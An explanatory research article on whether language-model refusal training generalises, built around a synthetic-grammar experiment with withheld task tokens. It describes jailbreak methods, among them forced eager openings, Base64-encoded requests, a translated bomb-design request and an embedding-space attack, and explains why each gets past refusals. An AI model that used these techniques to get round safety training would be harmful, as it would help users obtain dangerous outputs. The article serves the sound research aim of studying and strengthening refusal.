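# Synthetic grammars as a test of whether refusal training generalises

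## Refusal training and the inputs it never covered

Refusal training, or safety fine-tuning, is a late stage of language model training in which developers teach the model to decline requests they judge unsafe while still answering the rest. They can show it only a limited number of unsafe requests. Users later send others, in different wordings, languages and formats, and how far the refusals generalise to these is an open question. One way to study this is with a small artificial language. Researchers write its grammar, train a small model on strings from it, teach the model to refuse some of those strings while keeping certain symbols out of the refusal training, and then test it on strings that contain them.

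### How a model comes to refuse

Software splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, a language model computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections inside it. Training changes the weights so that the wanted tokens become more probable. A refusal, like any other output, is a run of tokens, such as "I can't help with that", that training has made the likely continuation of certain inputs.

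Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The model picks up grammar, facts, programming languages, dozens of human languages and many odd formats because they occur in the text, without anyone listing these abilities beforehand.

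A pretrained model continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. In instruction fine-tuning, developers train it further on instructions paired with suitable responses, until it does what an instruction asks. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, the main study of refusal in an artificial language, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) point out that a model trained this way will try any task that someone can put into words and that it is able to do.

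Safety fine-tuning is meant to make a model refuse unsafe requests. After instruction fine-tuning alone, a model would tell a user which tools they need to cut down a stop sign. The safety data pair requests like this one with refusals. They also pair harmless requests, such as which tools to use for pruning a tree, with ordinary answers, because a model trained only on refusals might begin to refuse everything about cutting. The simplest training method teaches the model to copy the preferred response. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of response that people rank highly, direct preference optimisation trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, and unlearning also lowers the probability of the unsafe answer. Commercial products often add external filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, but "refusal" here means only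 a response the model itself produces.

### Why the coverage is thin

Most companies do not publish what goes into each stage of training, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning of the smaller reasoning model used 2,268,468 prompts, of which 89,642, about 4%, came from three safety collections. A later stage of preference training added 11,881 safety prompts from the same collections. Prompts and tokens are different units, so the comparison is rough, but even at 10,000 tokens each, the 89,642 safety examples would amount to less than 0.02% of the pretraining text.

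The gap in variety matters more than the gap in size. Developers can collect existing text for pretraining, but somebody has to create refusal examples. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, describe existing safety data as heavily English and explain why that is slow to change. Native speakers willing to do such work are expensive and hard to recruit. Machine translation converts the words but doesn't substitute local extremist groups or slurs. Language models often refuse to write or translate harmful prompts, which makes it hard to use them to produce refusal training data.

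Later filtering removes more examples. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from harmful prompts, generates a refusal for each and keeps only the refusals that pass a check. A prompt with no passing refusal drops out of the data unless the developers retry it or pair it with a neutral refusal written for another prompt. Harmless examples can be even scarcer and less reliable, although they keep a model from refusing whole topics.

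The refusals in most training sets are also narrow, consisting of a few stock sentences. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) reports that models' answers to harmful instructions repeat one another far more than their answers to normal ones, and attributes this to training that maps a wide range of inputs to one nearly constant output. To test this, the study compared training on a fixed refusal with training on a fixed but unrelated sentence and on safety responses written for each prompt. The fixed refusal behaved like any other constant target. If this explanation is right, a model can do well in refusal training while learning little about what makes each request harmful.

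### Out-of-distribution for which stage?

The training distribution of a stage is the range of inputs its examples come from, and an input outside that range is out-of-distribution for that stage. The term is ambiguous unless the stage is specified. For example, a large model has probably been trained on a fair amount of Welsh in pretraining, but its refusal data may contain none. The stop-sign question in Welsh is then in-distribution for pretraining and out-of-distribution for safety fine-tuning.

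A later training stage can also cover inputs that an earlier stage did not. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) pretrained small models on artificial arithmetic problems of two to ten operations and then, in one condition, gave them reinforcement learning on problems of eleven to fourteen.

Pretraining covers a set of inputs P, and safety fine-tuning covers a set S. The inputs to worry about are those in P but not in S, because the model can follow them but has had no direct training in when to refuse them. An input outside both sets, such as a request in a newly invented script, is less of a concern because the model most likely cannot follow it.

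None of this shows that refusal fails on the uncovered inputs. Neural networks are useful because they generalise beyond their training examples, and developers rely on refusals learned in English carrying over to other languages. Among the open models that Neuwinger and colleagues tested, some refused about as reliably after translation and others much less reliably. Researchers can use the coverage gap to choose which inputs to test, but they still have to measure whether a model refuses them.

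### Two ways for refusal to fail

The idea that safety training might lag behind ability in this way is usually stated as Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) put it in *Jailbroken*. They proposed two hypotheses to explain jailbreaks, which are rewritten requests that obtain an answer the model would otherwise refuse. Their experiments used GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, models from spring 2023 that are now several generations old. The success rates are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but the two hypotheses have held up better.

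A model learns to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe. Competing objectives arise when these goals conflict, and a request can set the first two against the third. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for something the model should refuse and also tells it to begin its answer with eager agreement, which looks like a harmless instruction. The model's training discourages refusing harmless instructions, so it begins as told. A refusal would be very unusual text after such an opening, so the model tends to go on and answer the request. As a check, Wei and colleagues replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, and most of the effect disappeared.

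Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's abilities extend to an input but its safety training does not. An example is a request in Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and a few other characters. A large model learns to read Base64 from the web, but its refusal data probably contain no Base64 requests. The model therefore decodes the request and may answer it, though it would refuse the same request in plain English. Wei and colleagues illustrated this with the stop-sign question, one of the milder items in their test set.

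The most telling evidence comes from the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which could not understand the encoded requests and so had nothing harmful to say in reply. GPT-4 could read them and sometimes complied, so the vulnerability appeared together with the ability. Wei and colleagues conclude that scale alone will not fix mismatched generalisation and may worsen it, because the safety data must cover every new ability acquired in pretraining. They argue that safety mechanisms have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, but do not claim that a fix is impossible.

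Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation call for different remedies. Competing objectives arise from what training optimises, so more varied refusal examples would not obviously remove the problem. Mismatched generalisation depends on which inputs refusal training covers and how far the model's learning generalises beyond them, and an experimenter can vary that coverage directly.

### Why a commercial model cannot settle it

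The explanation of the Base64 result depends on a guess about what the safety data left out. Wei and colleagues write that the mismatch "likely" occurs, and they concede that with proprietary models they have only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses.

Three years on, the data are no easier to inspect. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, though the two figures are not fully comparable because the index had changed many of its criteria and some of its companies. Training data were among the topics on which the companies disclosed least. None of the 13 adequately disclosed how far its training data overlap with the tests it reports, so an outsider who sends a supposedly novel input cannot confirm that it is novel. If the model refuses,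 the refusal may have generalised, the developers may have recently trained on that format, or a filter may be responsible. Developers also update their models without much notice, so Wei and colleagues collected the data for each model within six days to limit the effect of updates.

It is also hard to define "unsafe". Jain and colleagues give three short requests: to design a bomb, to design a cycle and to provide the history of bombs. Only the first is unsafe, because it combines "design" with "bomb". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) makes a similar point about words such as "inject" and "execute", which look alarming in a safety dataset but are routine in database work. People also disagree about hard cases. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check their prompts, the experts endorsed 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. They often rejected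 a "benign" label because the softened prompt still seemed harmful to them. This disagreement affects every count of failures to refuse or of refusals of harmless requests.

A fully open model such as Olmo 3 avoids the problem of secret training data, and for some purposes researchers should use one. Anyone can search its training data for an exact string, but a search cannot easily rule out that pretraining included an equivalent input in different words. The training stages also overlap, since Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data into the middle of base-model training. Restarting training with one change to pretraining is expensive. They put a full training run of the larger model at about 56 days on 1,024 processors, or $2.75 million. Repeating only the later stages would cost much less, but it would not make the boundary of "unsafe" any clearer.

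### What an artificial language supplies

The experimenter writes the rules that generate every string in an artificial language, and so knows what each training stage contains. Zhang and colleagues built one to study reasoning for this reason. They kept the data for each stage separate, trained models of 100 million parameters, and varied the share of pretraining data that put the arithmetic in a second kind of story setting. Later reinforcement learning failed to carry over to that setting when the share was zero or 0.1%, but succeeded at 1%, even on the longest problems. They did not test refusal, but nobody could have located that threshold in a web-scale corpus of unknown composition.

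Jain and colleagues apply the same approach to safety. Each input in their language contains task tokens, which specify an operation, as a verb like "design" does, and text tokens, which specify what to operate on, as "bicycle" or "bomb" does. A fixed rule marks certain combinations of the two as unsafe, so no rater has to judge them. As with designing a bicycle or a bomb, the same task token can be safe with one kind of text and unsafe with another. The model refuses by producing a single symbol, the null token, which is more realistic than it may seem because real refusals are so uniform.

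In a synthetic grammar, researchers can know exactly which inputs are new to safety fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues withheld two of twelve task tokens from it, though the model had learned both in pretraining. Each withheld token has a synonym among the other ten, a different symbol for exactly the same operation, and that synonym is included in refusal training. An unsafe request can therefore be written in two equivalent ways, one inside the distribution of safety fine-tuning and one outside it. Translation in natural language is not guaranteed to preserve meaning this exactly.

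The test is whether a model that refuses a request written with familiar symbols also refuses the same request written with a symbol that refusal training left out. The model should refuse both versions if its refusal depends on the operation requested, but it will carry out the second if its refusal depends on the symbols used in safety fine-tuning.

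## How the artificial language is built

Jain and colleagues built their artificial language with a separate generator for each part of an instruction. A probabilistic grammar produces the strings of text tokens. The operations are one-to-one mappings on the vocabulary, and each task token names one of them. A complete item consists of two task tokens, a string of text tokens and the output the model should give. In the slides for their paper, Jain and colleagues explain that they wanted fine control over which samples are safe, which are unsafe and which jailbreaks they could construct.

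A toy language with only four text tokens, w, x, y and z, is small enough to work through by hand.

### A grammar that generates text

A context-free grammar produces strings by repeated replacement. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, give the standard definition, which has four parts:

- Terminals are the symbols that can appear in a finished string.
- Non-terminals are placeholders for pieces of string still to be worked out, as "noun phrase" is in a school grammar.
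- The root, or start symbol, is the non-terminal from which every string begins.
- Production rules each replace one non-terminal with a sequence of symbols.

In a context-free grammar, a rule can replace its non-terminal regardless of the symbols around it. In a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), each rule also has a probability, and the probabilities of the rules for each non-terminal add up to 1. Jain and colleagues write such a grammar as PCFG(γ, T, NT, R, P), where γ is the root, T the terminals, NT the non-terminals, R the rules and P their probabilities.

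The toy grammar has five non-terminals, each with two rules of probability 1/2:

```
γ → A B   or   B A
A → M M   or   M N
B → N N   or   N M
M → w x   or   y w
N → z y   or   x z
```

To generate a string, start with γ and keep replacing until only terminals remain. One possible run is:

```
γ
A B
M N N M
w x z y z y w x
```

This run involved seven choices between two rules (one for γ, one each for A and B, and four for the row below), so its probability is (1/2)⁷, or 1/128. The grammar generates 128 strings of eight tokens, all equally likely, out of the 65,536 that four symbols could form. The training samples contain only the bottom line of each run, so a model has to infer the structure above it.

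The toy grammar is layered, meaning each symbol belongs to one level and its rules produce only symbols from the level below. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used layered grammars to study how transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, learn hierarchical structure. Jain and colleagues based the depth of their grammars on that work. Their trees have six levels, compared with four in the toy grammar.

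In a tree of fixed depth, no symbol can reappear inside its own expansion, so the grammar has no equivalent of English clauses nested inside one another. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) defends this kind of restriction on the ground that limits on human working memory make deep nesting rare in natural language. Leaving out recursion also makes a test of refusal easier to interpret, because the model is less likely to fail on the grammar itself. Schulz and colleagues found that deep recursion was the main difficulty even for small transformers that otherwise performed well.

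Jain and colleagues gave every rule for a given non-terminal the same probability, for simplicity, and left other settings to future work. Allen-Zhu and Li, who made the same choice, explain that very rare rules are hard to learn and need larger networks and longer training.

### From trees to training strings

A grammar from Jain and colleagues produces strings of 50 to 75 tokens when generation starts at the root. For pretraining, they cut a window of 15 to 25 tokens from a random place in each string. For safety fine-tuning, they start lower in the grammar, from a non-terminal at level three, which yields 15 to 25 tokens without any cutting. Cropping the pretraining strings therefore keeps the length range the same across the two training stages.

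The text also differs between the stages in how many level-three nodes it spans. A level-three node yields at most about 25 tokens, so a window of similar length cut at random from a longer string will usually contain pieces from more than one such node, while a string in safety fine-tuning comes from a single node. This difference matters for one of the test sets described below.

The language is probably quite easy to parse. Allen-Zhu and Li wanted hard grammars, so some of theirs have only three terminals, and a string can run to 729 symbols. With so few terminals, the same short sequence can arise in many ways, so working out the structure requires comparing possibilities across the whole string. They found that grammars with more terminals are generally easier. Jain and colleagues print an example string of 24 text tokens, 18 of them different. It breaks into recognisable groups of three,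 such as "2d 2e 2f", which occurs twice. An easy language suits a study of refusal, but the results come from a much simpler one than the term "context-free grammar" might suggest.

### Task tokens as one-to-one mappings

A task token tells the model how to transform the text. It stands for a mapping that sends every symbol in the vocabulary to a symbol in the same vocabulary, with no two symbols sharing a destination. Mathematicians call such a mapping a bijection. In the toy language, the mapping f is:

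w → x, x → y, y → z, z → w

Applying the mapping to the text w x z y gives x y w z. The output always has as many tokens as the text, and anyone who knows the mapping can check it position by position.

The idea of task tokens comes from *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), which studies whether transformers can combine operations they have learned separately. Its training strings include tokens that specify which functions to apply, so the task is unambiguous. Natural instructions are rarely this clear, and a model that gives a vague answer to "tell me about locks" may have refused or misunderstood. In the artificial language, refusal has its own symbol, so it is easy to distinguish from a wrong answer.

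Jain and colleagues put two task tokens in every input, and the correct output comes from applying their two mappings in turn. If the toy token D stands for f, the model should respond to D D w x z y by applying f twice. The text w x z y becomes x y w z and then y z x w, which is the correct output. If the two mappings differ, their order could change the result. The paper's notation is inconsistent about which mapping comes first, but the design doesn't depend on this. Each input has two operations so that one can be safe while the other is unsafe, which allows a test modelled on requests that mix the two.

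The full language has 12 task tokens, and Jain and colleagues draw the two for each pretraining item at random.

### Why pretraining uses four grammars

With a single grammar, a model could do well by memorising a lookup table. It would learn that a given pair of task tokens turns one symbol into another and apply that rule at each position, ignoring the rest of the string. Such a model would be of little use for studying language models, which have to interpret words in context.

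Jain and colleagues therefore pretrain on text from four grammars that differ only in their lowest level, and the same task token can stand for different mappings in different grammars. Suppose that D means f in the toy grammar but sends w to z in another. When D is followed by a w, the model has to infer from the surrounding tokens which grammar produced the text. English verbs work somewhat like this, since the meaning of "run" depends on whether its object is a bath or a company.

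It is less clear how much context the model needs. Jain and colleagues made sure that the text tokens of the four grammars "do not completely overlap". If some symbols occur in only one grammar, the model can identify that grammar from a single such symbol anywhere in the string, without parsing anything. The design rules out a lookup that ignores the context entirely, but it may still permit a shallow lookup based on such a symbol.

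Safety fine-tuning uses only one of the four grammars, again for simplicity, and each task token has one fixed meaning in that stage. The model sees text from the other three grammars in pretraining but not in refusal training, much like the withheld task tokens. Jain and colleagues do not report an attack that uses this text.

### Unsafe combinations

Jain and colleagues divide the non-terminals at level three into safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant nodes so that safety depends on the combination of task and text. In the toy grammar, which is shallower, A stands in for a safe-dominant node and B for an unsafe-dominant one. A can generate w x z y and B can generate z y w x. These strings contain the same four tokens, so a model has to use their order to tell them apart.

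The split was at level three because a split at level two would have involved fewer non-terminals and made the classification too easy, while a split further down would have left very short strings.

Ten task tokens appear in safety fine-tuning, and each kind of node has its own list of which are safe and which are unsafe. With text from a safe-dominant node, eight are safe and two unsafe, and with text from an unsafe-dominant node the numbers are reversed. Two tokens are safe with both kinds of text, two are unsafe with both, and the other six are safe only with text from a safe-dominant node. Jain and colleagues compare the uneven lists to real verbs, since "destroy" appears in unsafe requests more often than "purchase" does.

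An input has two task tokens, and it counts as unsafe only if both are unsafe with its text. It counts as safe only if both are safe. Everything else is mixed. If a token may appear twice, there are 10 × 10 = 100 ordered pairs for each kind of text:

| Text from | Both tokens safe | Both tokens unsafe | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-dominant node | 8 × 8 = 64 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 |
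| Unsafe-dominant node | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 |

Jain and colleagues do not state whether the two tokens must differ. If they must, each row has 90 pairs, divided into 56, 2 and 32 in the upper row and 2, 56 and 32 in the lower row. The counts do not show the proportions in the training data, because the researchers first decide whether an item will be safe or unsafe and then sample tokens to fit.

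Of the 100 pairs of task tokens, 36 are made up only of the six variable tokens. These pairs are safe with one kind of text and unsafe with the other, so a model has to consider both the tokens and the text, as intended. Another 56 pairs appear in safety fine-tuning with only one label, so a model could classify them from the task tokens alone. For example, an always-safe token paired with a variable one occurs only with safe-dominant text, because with the other kind it would be mixed. The remaining eight pairs combine an always-safe token with an always-unsafe one and are mixed with either kind of text.

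The model learns to output the transformed text if the input is safe, and the null token, written "a", at every position if it is unsafe. The correct output for an unsafe string of 20 text tokens is therefore 20 null tokens. Unsafe strings are not harmful in themselves, and the model can learn which inputs to refuse only from the examples.

### The withheld task tokens

The toy language also needs a counterpart to the two task tokens that Jain and colleagues withhold from safety fine-tuning. Let K be that token and D its synonym, so that both stand for f. Let D be one of the variable tokens, safe with text from A and unsafe with text from B. The items are then:

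| Item | Task tokens | Text tokens | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe item in refusal training | D D | w x z y | y z x w |
| Unsafe item in refusal training | D D | z y w x | a a a a |
| Withheld test item | K D | z y w x | a a a a if refusal carries over, x w y z if it does not |

The last two items specify the same transformation of the same text. The token K appears in neither the safe nor the unsafe half of refusal training, so the model sees no examples of refusing or answering a request that contains it. The data therefore give the model no direct reason to treat K as harmless or suspicious. If the model complies with a request containing K, it does so because of what it learned before refusal training.

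*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), by an overlapping team, describes a similar earlier experiment. Several task tokens were all instructions to count symbols in a string, and the researchers fine-tuned the model with only one of them. In pretraining, one token had appeared with every symbol the model might have to count, while another had appeared with only one symbol. A difference between the tokens after fine-tuning could therefore come partly from pretraining, and the researchers point to this asymmetry in explaining their result. Jain and colleagues drew all 12 tokens at random from one pool, which should give synonyms much the same pretraining history and so makes for a cleaner comparison.

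Jain and colleagues liken a withheld token to a request in another language. They show Llama-2 70B chat, an open model from Meta, declining to help design a bomb when asked in English but responding when asked in Kannada, a language of southern India. They offer this single exchange as an illustration. The analogy is loose because translation replaces every word of a request, whereas in the withheld test set only one of the two task tokens is new to refusal training, and the other task token and all the text are familiar. A closer parallel would be an English request with a single word in Kannada. The test should be easier for the model than a full translation, because most of the cues that accompanied refusal in training are still there.

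### The other test sets

Every test set contains 1,000 newly sampled items. Two contain ordinary safe and unsafe inputs, to check that refusal training worked on the material it covered. Another uses an attack on the network's internals. Text enters a transformer as lists of numbers called embeddings, one list per token, and an attacker with access to the weights can append extra lists that match no token. Jain and colleagues adjust these extra lists in ten small steps, each in the direction that makes the forbidden output more probable, and limit their total size. Appending more lists makes the attack stronger. No user could type such an input, so the attack has little bearing on whether refusal extends to unfamiliar symbols.

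The remaining two test sets combine safe and unsafe parts. Jain and colleagues present them as models of competing objectives, which Wei and colleagues describe as a conflict between following instructions and being safe.

Each example in the mixed-task set pairs a safe task token with an unsafe one. The natural-language counterpart is a request for both the history and the design of a bomb. If the toy language had a task token H, for "history", that was safe with both kinds of text, the input D H z y w x would be mixed, because D is unsafe with this text and H is not. The parallel with English is imperfect because a person could supply the history and decline the rest. In the artificial language, the two mappings act in sequence on the same symbols and produce a single output string, so the model has no safe half to deliver separately.

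In the mixed-text set the task tokens are ordinary and the text is the unusual part. Jain and colleagues generate it from a common ancestor of safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant nodes, so that it can contain material from both, and they choose task tokens that are safe with one kind and unsafe with the other. Their example asks a model to design a cycle and a bomb. The eight-token string generated from the toy grammar is of this type, since its first half comes from A and its second half from B:

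D D w x z y z y w x

Here a model could in principle split its answer, transforming the first four tokens and giving null tokens for the rest.

Both sets consist of combinations that safety fine-tuning leaves out. In that stage, the two task tokens are always both safe or both unsafe, and the text always comes from a single level-three node, so there are no mixed task pairs and no mixed text. Refusal training includes every symbol in these tests, but not in these arrangements. Pretraining, however, draws task tokens at random and cuts its text from whole trees, so it includes mixed task pairs and probably a good deal of mixed text.

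Some combinations in the mixed-task set are also newer to the model than others. There are 64 mixed combinations of task pair and text type, 32 for each type. In 48 of them, the pair occurs in refusal training, but only with the other type of text. In the other 16, the pair never occurs there. Among the 48, pairs tested with safe-dominant text have appeared only in inputs the model learned to refuse, and pairs tested with unsafe-dominant text only in inputs it learned to answer. A model that relied on the task tokens alone would refuse the first group and answer the second, and a single average over the whole set would hide this difference.

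A model may therefore comply with a mixed input for either of two reasons. The safe part may have pulled it towards following instructions, as Jain and colleagues intend, or its training may not have covered that combination, which would be mismatched generalisation. An experimenter could tell these apart by adding some mixed inputs to refusal training, with null tokens as the correct output, and testing the model on the mixed combinations left out.

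## Withheld, never-seen and recombined symbols

The phrase "unseen token" can mean three things in a refusal test. A withheld symbol, such as K in the toy language, appears in pretraining and is missing only from safety fine-tuning. A never-seen symbol appears in no training stage. A recombined input contains only symbols from refusal training, but in an arrangement that was not used there, such as D H followed by unsafe text. A failure to refuse means something different in each case, mainly because the model may be able to perform the requested task in some cases and not in others.

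### What a failure to refuse would show

If a model refuses D D z y w x but transforms the text correctly when K replaces one of the Ds, the failure is mismatched generalisation. The correct output also shows that the model can perform the transformation, since it is very unlikely to produce a correct string of 15 to 25 tokens by chance.

A refusal is harder to interpret. The model may have recognised the operation that K stands for, or it may refuse anything that contains K. An experimenter can find out by also testing K with safe text:

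| Output for K with safe text | Output for K with unsafe text | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct transformation | Null tokens | Refusal carried over to K |
| Correct transformation | Correct transformation | Ability extends to K, refusal does not |
| Null tokens | Null tokens | The model refuses any input with K in it |
| Wrong symbols | Wrong symbols | The model cannot carry out K, or can no longer do so |

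If K is replaced with Q, a token that is in the vocabulary but occurs in no training string, nothing in training indicates which of the 24 one-to-one mappings on four symbols Q stands for. The model may output null tokens, treat Q like some familiar token, or produce a jumble. A jumble is neither compliance nor refusal, but an experimenter who counts every output without null tokens as a failed refusal would record it as a successful jailbreak.

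A refusal test is informative only if the model could carry out the request. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, gave harmless replies to Base64 requests, which it could not read. The compliance rate compares each output symbol with the one the instruction asked for, so nonsense doesn't count as a jailbreak. But a low rate could mean either refusal or confusion, so the experimenter also has to count null tokens.

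With recombined inputs, there is less doubt about the model's ability, because pretraining drew pairs of task tokens at random, but it is difficult to decide what the model should do. Jain and colleagues left mixed inputs out of refusal training, so a model that carries out D H with unsafe text has broken no rule it was taught, though it has failed to infer the stricter rule that a single unsafe part is enough to require refusal. A cleaner test of recombination would leave one pair of unsafe tokens out of refusal training while showing each token in other unsafe pairs. The rule already taught would then determine the correct output.

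### Tasks that a model can solve with new symbols

Most research on never-seen symbols concerns reasoning, and it uses tasks that a model can solve without knowing what the symbols mean. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, define a family of these, which they call template tasks. A template is a string with placeholders, and each placeholder stands for any symbol, with different placeholders standing for different symbols. The simplest task has two templates:

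```
α α  →  +1   (same, same)
α β  →  −1   (same, different)
```

The training data might contain AA and BB with the label +1, and AB and BA with the label −1. The test then uses CC and CD, where neither C nor D occurs in training. A model can label both correctly if it learned to compare the two positions, but memorised facts about A and B will not help. Templates may also contain fixed symbols. One of the paper's examples is a short program that sets two variables and prints one of them, where the variable names do not affect the answer.

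Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that fully connected networks, an older and simpler design than the transformer, fail on new symbols however much data they train on. In a simplified version of such a network, the prediction for a new string depends on how similar it is to each training string, measured by counting the positions where the two have the same symbol. CC has no symbol in common with AA or AB, so it is equally unlike both, and the network has no basis for choosing a label. A transformer's attention mechanism compares the positions within a string. The two positions match in CC, as they do in AA, which makes CC measurably more like AA than AB, whatever the symbols are.

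Their main theorem for transformers gives a bound on the error for any string that fits one of the templates, including strings made entirely of new symbols:

```
|prediction − correct label|  ≤  C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ)
```

The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − exp(−cn), where n is the number of training examples. C and c are constants that depend on the task. The diversity ρ measures how evenly different symbols are spread across the training data. It equals 1 divided by the highest probability, within any template, that a particular symbol fills one of the placeholders. With 100 equally likely symbols and the template αβ, each symbol appears in 2% of the strings, so ρ is 50. Both n and ρ must grow for the error bound to approach zero. A million examples built from ten symbols would not be enough, because the second term would stay the same.

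The theorem also assumes a one-layer transformer in the limit of infinite width, where training adjusts only the final layer and leaves the other weights at their random starting values. The templates must be finite in number, and no string may fit more than one. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained all the weights of ordinary two-layer transformers and found that performance on new symbols improved with more data. But they set the size of the alphabet equal to the number of examples, so these experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from more symbols and how much from more examples. Even the simple tasks needed a surprising amount of data. Adding one trainable number to each attention head, to make comparisons between positions easier, reduced the data needed by about a factor of ten on several tasks.

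The results are worse when the answer is a new symbol, as when a model that has learned to copy A, B and C has to copy D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that early training does not improve an attention-only network's prediction of D in the limit of very long embeddings. A second added number per head, which lets a token pass more directly from input to output, removes this limitation.

### Why unused symbols become alike

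In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found that the repair for copying is not enough when a problem contains several new symbols. They attribute this to how the model represents tokens. A transformer has an embedding for each token it reads and an output vector, another list of numbers, for each token it might produce. It compares its internal state with every output vector, and the closer the match, the more probable the token. Many models use the same vector as a token's embedding and its output vector.

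Each training step moves the output vector of the correct token towards the internal state and moves the others away, in proportion to the probability the model gave them. An unused token is never correct, so it only ever moves away. Two unused tokens move away from the same states by almost the same amounts. Weight decay, a routine setting that pulls all weights towards zero, meanwhile shrinks whatever difference remains between them. Lazić and colleagues prove that the distance between two such vectors changes in one step of gradient descent by

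```
new distance  ≤  (1 − λη + η·r²·p) × old distance
```

where λ is the strength of weight decay, η the learning rate, r the maximum length of the internal state, and p the highest probability the model gives either token on any training example. The distance shrinks whenever r²p is smaller than λ. As the model learns that these tokens never occur, p approaches zero and the vectors collapse together.

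The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, a more elaborate method that is standard for transformers. Collapse also occurred with AdamW, even without weight decay, so the inequality cannot be the whole explanation. The shared movement is probably part of it, since it can make two vectors point the same way without bringing them closer together.

Lazić and colleagues tested the consequences on logic problems such as "If A then B. A. Is B true?", with up to 20 statements and 40 rules. They trained ten-layer transformers of 60 to 75 million parameters to write out each step of the reasoning, using between 150 and 9,600 different names for the statements. They kept another 100 tokens out of training, then used them in the tests to replace either the statement in question or every statement in the problem.

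A standard transformer failed both tests, although its output looked orderly. In one example, the model copied a rule that "enchanting" implied the new token, but wrote "perfect" in place of that token. It then reasoned from the altered rule and concluded that the answer was no. When a new token appeared among the facts, the model often left it out. In a refusal test, a model that made similar errors might fluently answer a different request, and a rater who saw only that it had answered would mistakenly count a failure to refuse.

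The proposed remedies combine varied training names with two changes to the model. One is copy attention, an extra component that adds the embeddings of input tokens directly to the final stage. The other prevents collapse by either freezing the token vectors at their random starting values or resetting them periodically during the 50,000 training steps.

| Treatment of token vectors | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
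|---|---|---|
| Trained as usual | Fails with one or more new symbols | Lasting success with one new symbol only after training on 9,600 names; fails if all are new |
| Frozen | Handles new symbols | Handles them with higher accuracy or fewer training names |
| Reset every 100 steps throughout | Handles new symbols if training names are varied enough | Handles new symbols |
| Reset every 100 steps for the first 10,000 | Fails once the resets stop | Handles new symbols except after training on only 150 names |

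The last row is evidence against collapse as a complete explanation. After the resets stopped, the vectors of the unused tokens collapsed again, reaching a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are perpendicular), yet the model with copy attention could still tell the symbols apart. Small models with frozen vectors were also considerably worse at predicting ordinary web text, so developers of general-purpose models are unlikely to adopt this remedy.

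Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, of which 99 are deliberately unused. In the instruction-tuned 1-billion-parameter version, the average cosine similarity was 0.78 among the unused tokens and 0.09 among a random sample of used ones. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.24 and 0.01. Collapse therefore occurs in real models, though much more weakly in the larger ones.

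Lazić and colleagues then fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on logic problems. It reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps when the names were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unused tokens. Collapse may explain the slower learning, but the model had also seen adjectives and letters in ordinary use during pretraining. Testing unused tokens with fresh random vectors would separate the two explanations.

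The Gemma models also provide weak evidence about withheld symbols. The vectors of some tokens, often pieces of web-page code or non-Latin scripts, became more similar after instruction tuning. For one pair of code fragments, the similarity rose from −0.044 to 0.273. Lazić and colleagues suspect that these tokens were rare in the instruction data, though they could not confirm this, and they doubt that the change does much harm. If refusal training had the same effect on a withheld task token, the model might become worse at that task, which testing the token with safe text would reveal.

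### Classifying inputs with fresh symbols

A model doesn't have to produce a new symbol to refuse, because the null token is already familiar. Choosing between refusing and answering is closer to sorting inputs into two fixed classes. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, study this kind of problem in the abstract and do not deal with refusal. They keep the template tasks and the transformer in which only the last layer is trainable, but replace the earlier theorem's squared error with logistic loss, a standard choice for classification.

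Guan and Bradic begin with an ideal classifier whose only input is the template a string came from. Training on a real dataset departs from this ideal because examples share symbols by chance. If AB and AC both occur, for instance, the model may learn something about A in particular. Two strings that each use two symbols from an alphabet of 100 share at least one symbol about 4% of the time, and with an alphabet of ten this rises to about 38%. Guan and Bradic record these overlaps in a collision graph, in which each example is a point coloured by its template and a line joins any two examples that overlap.

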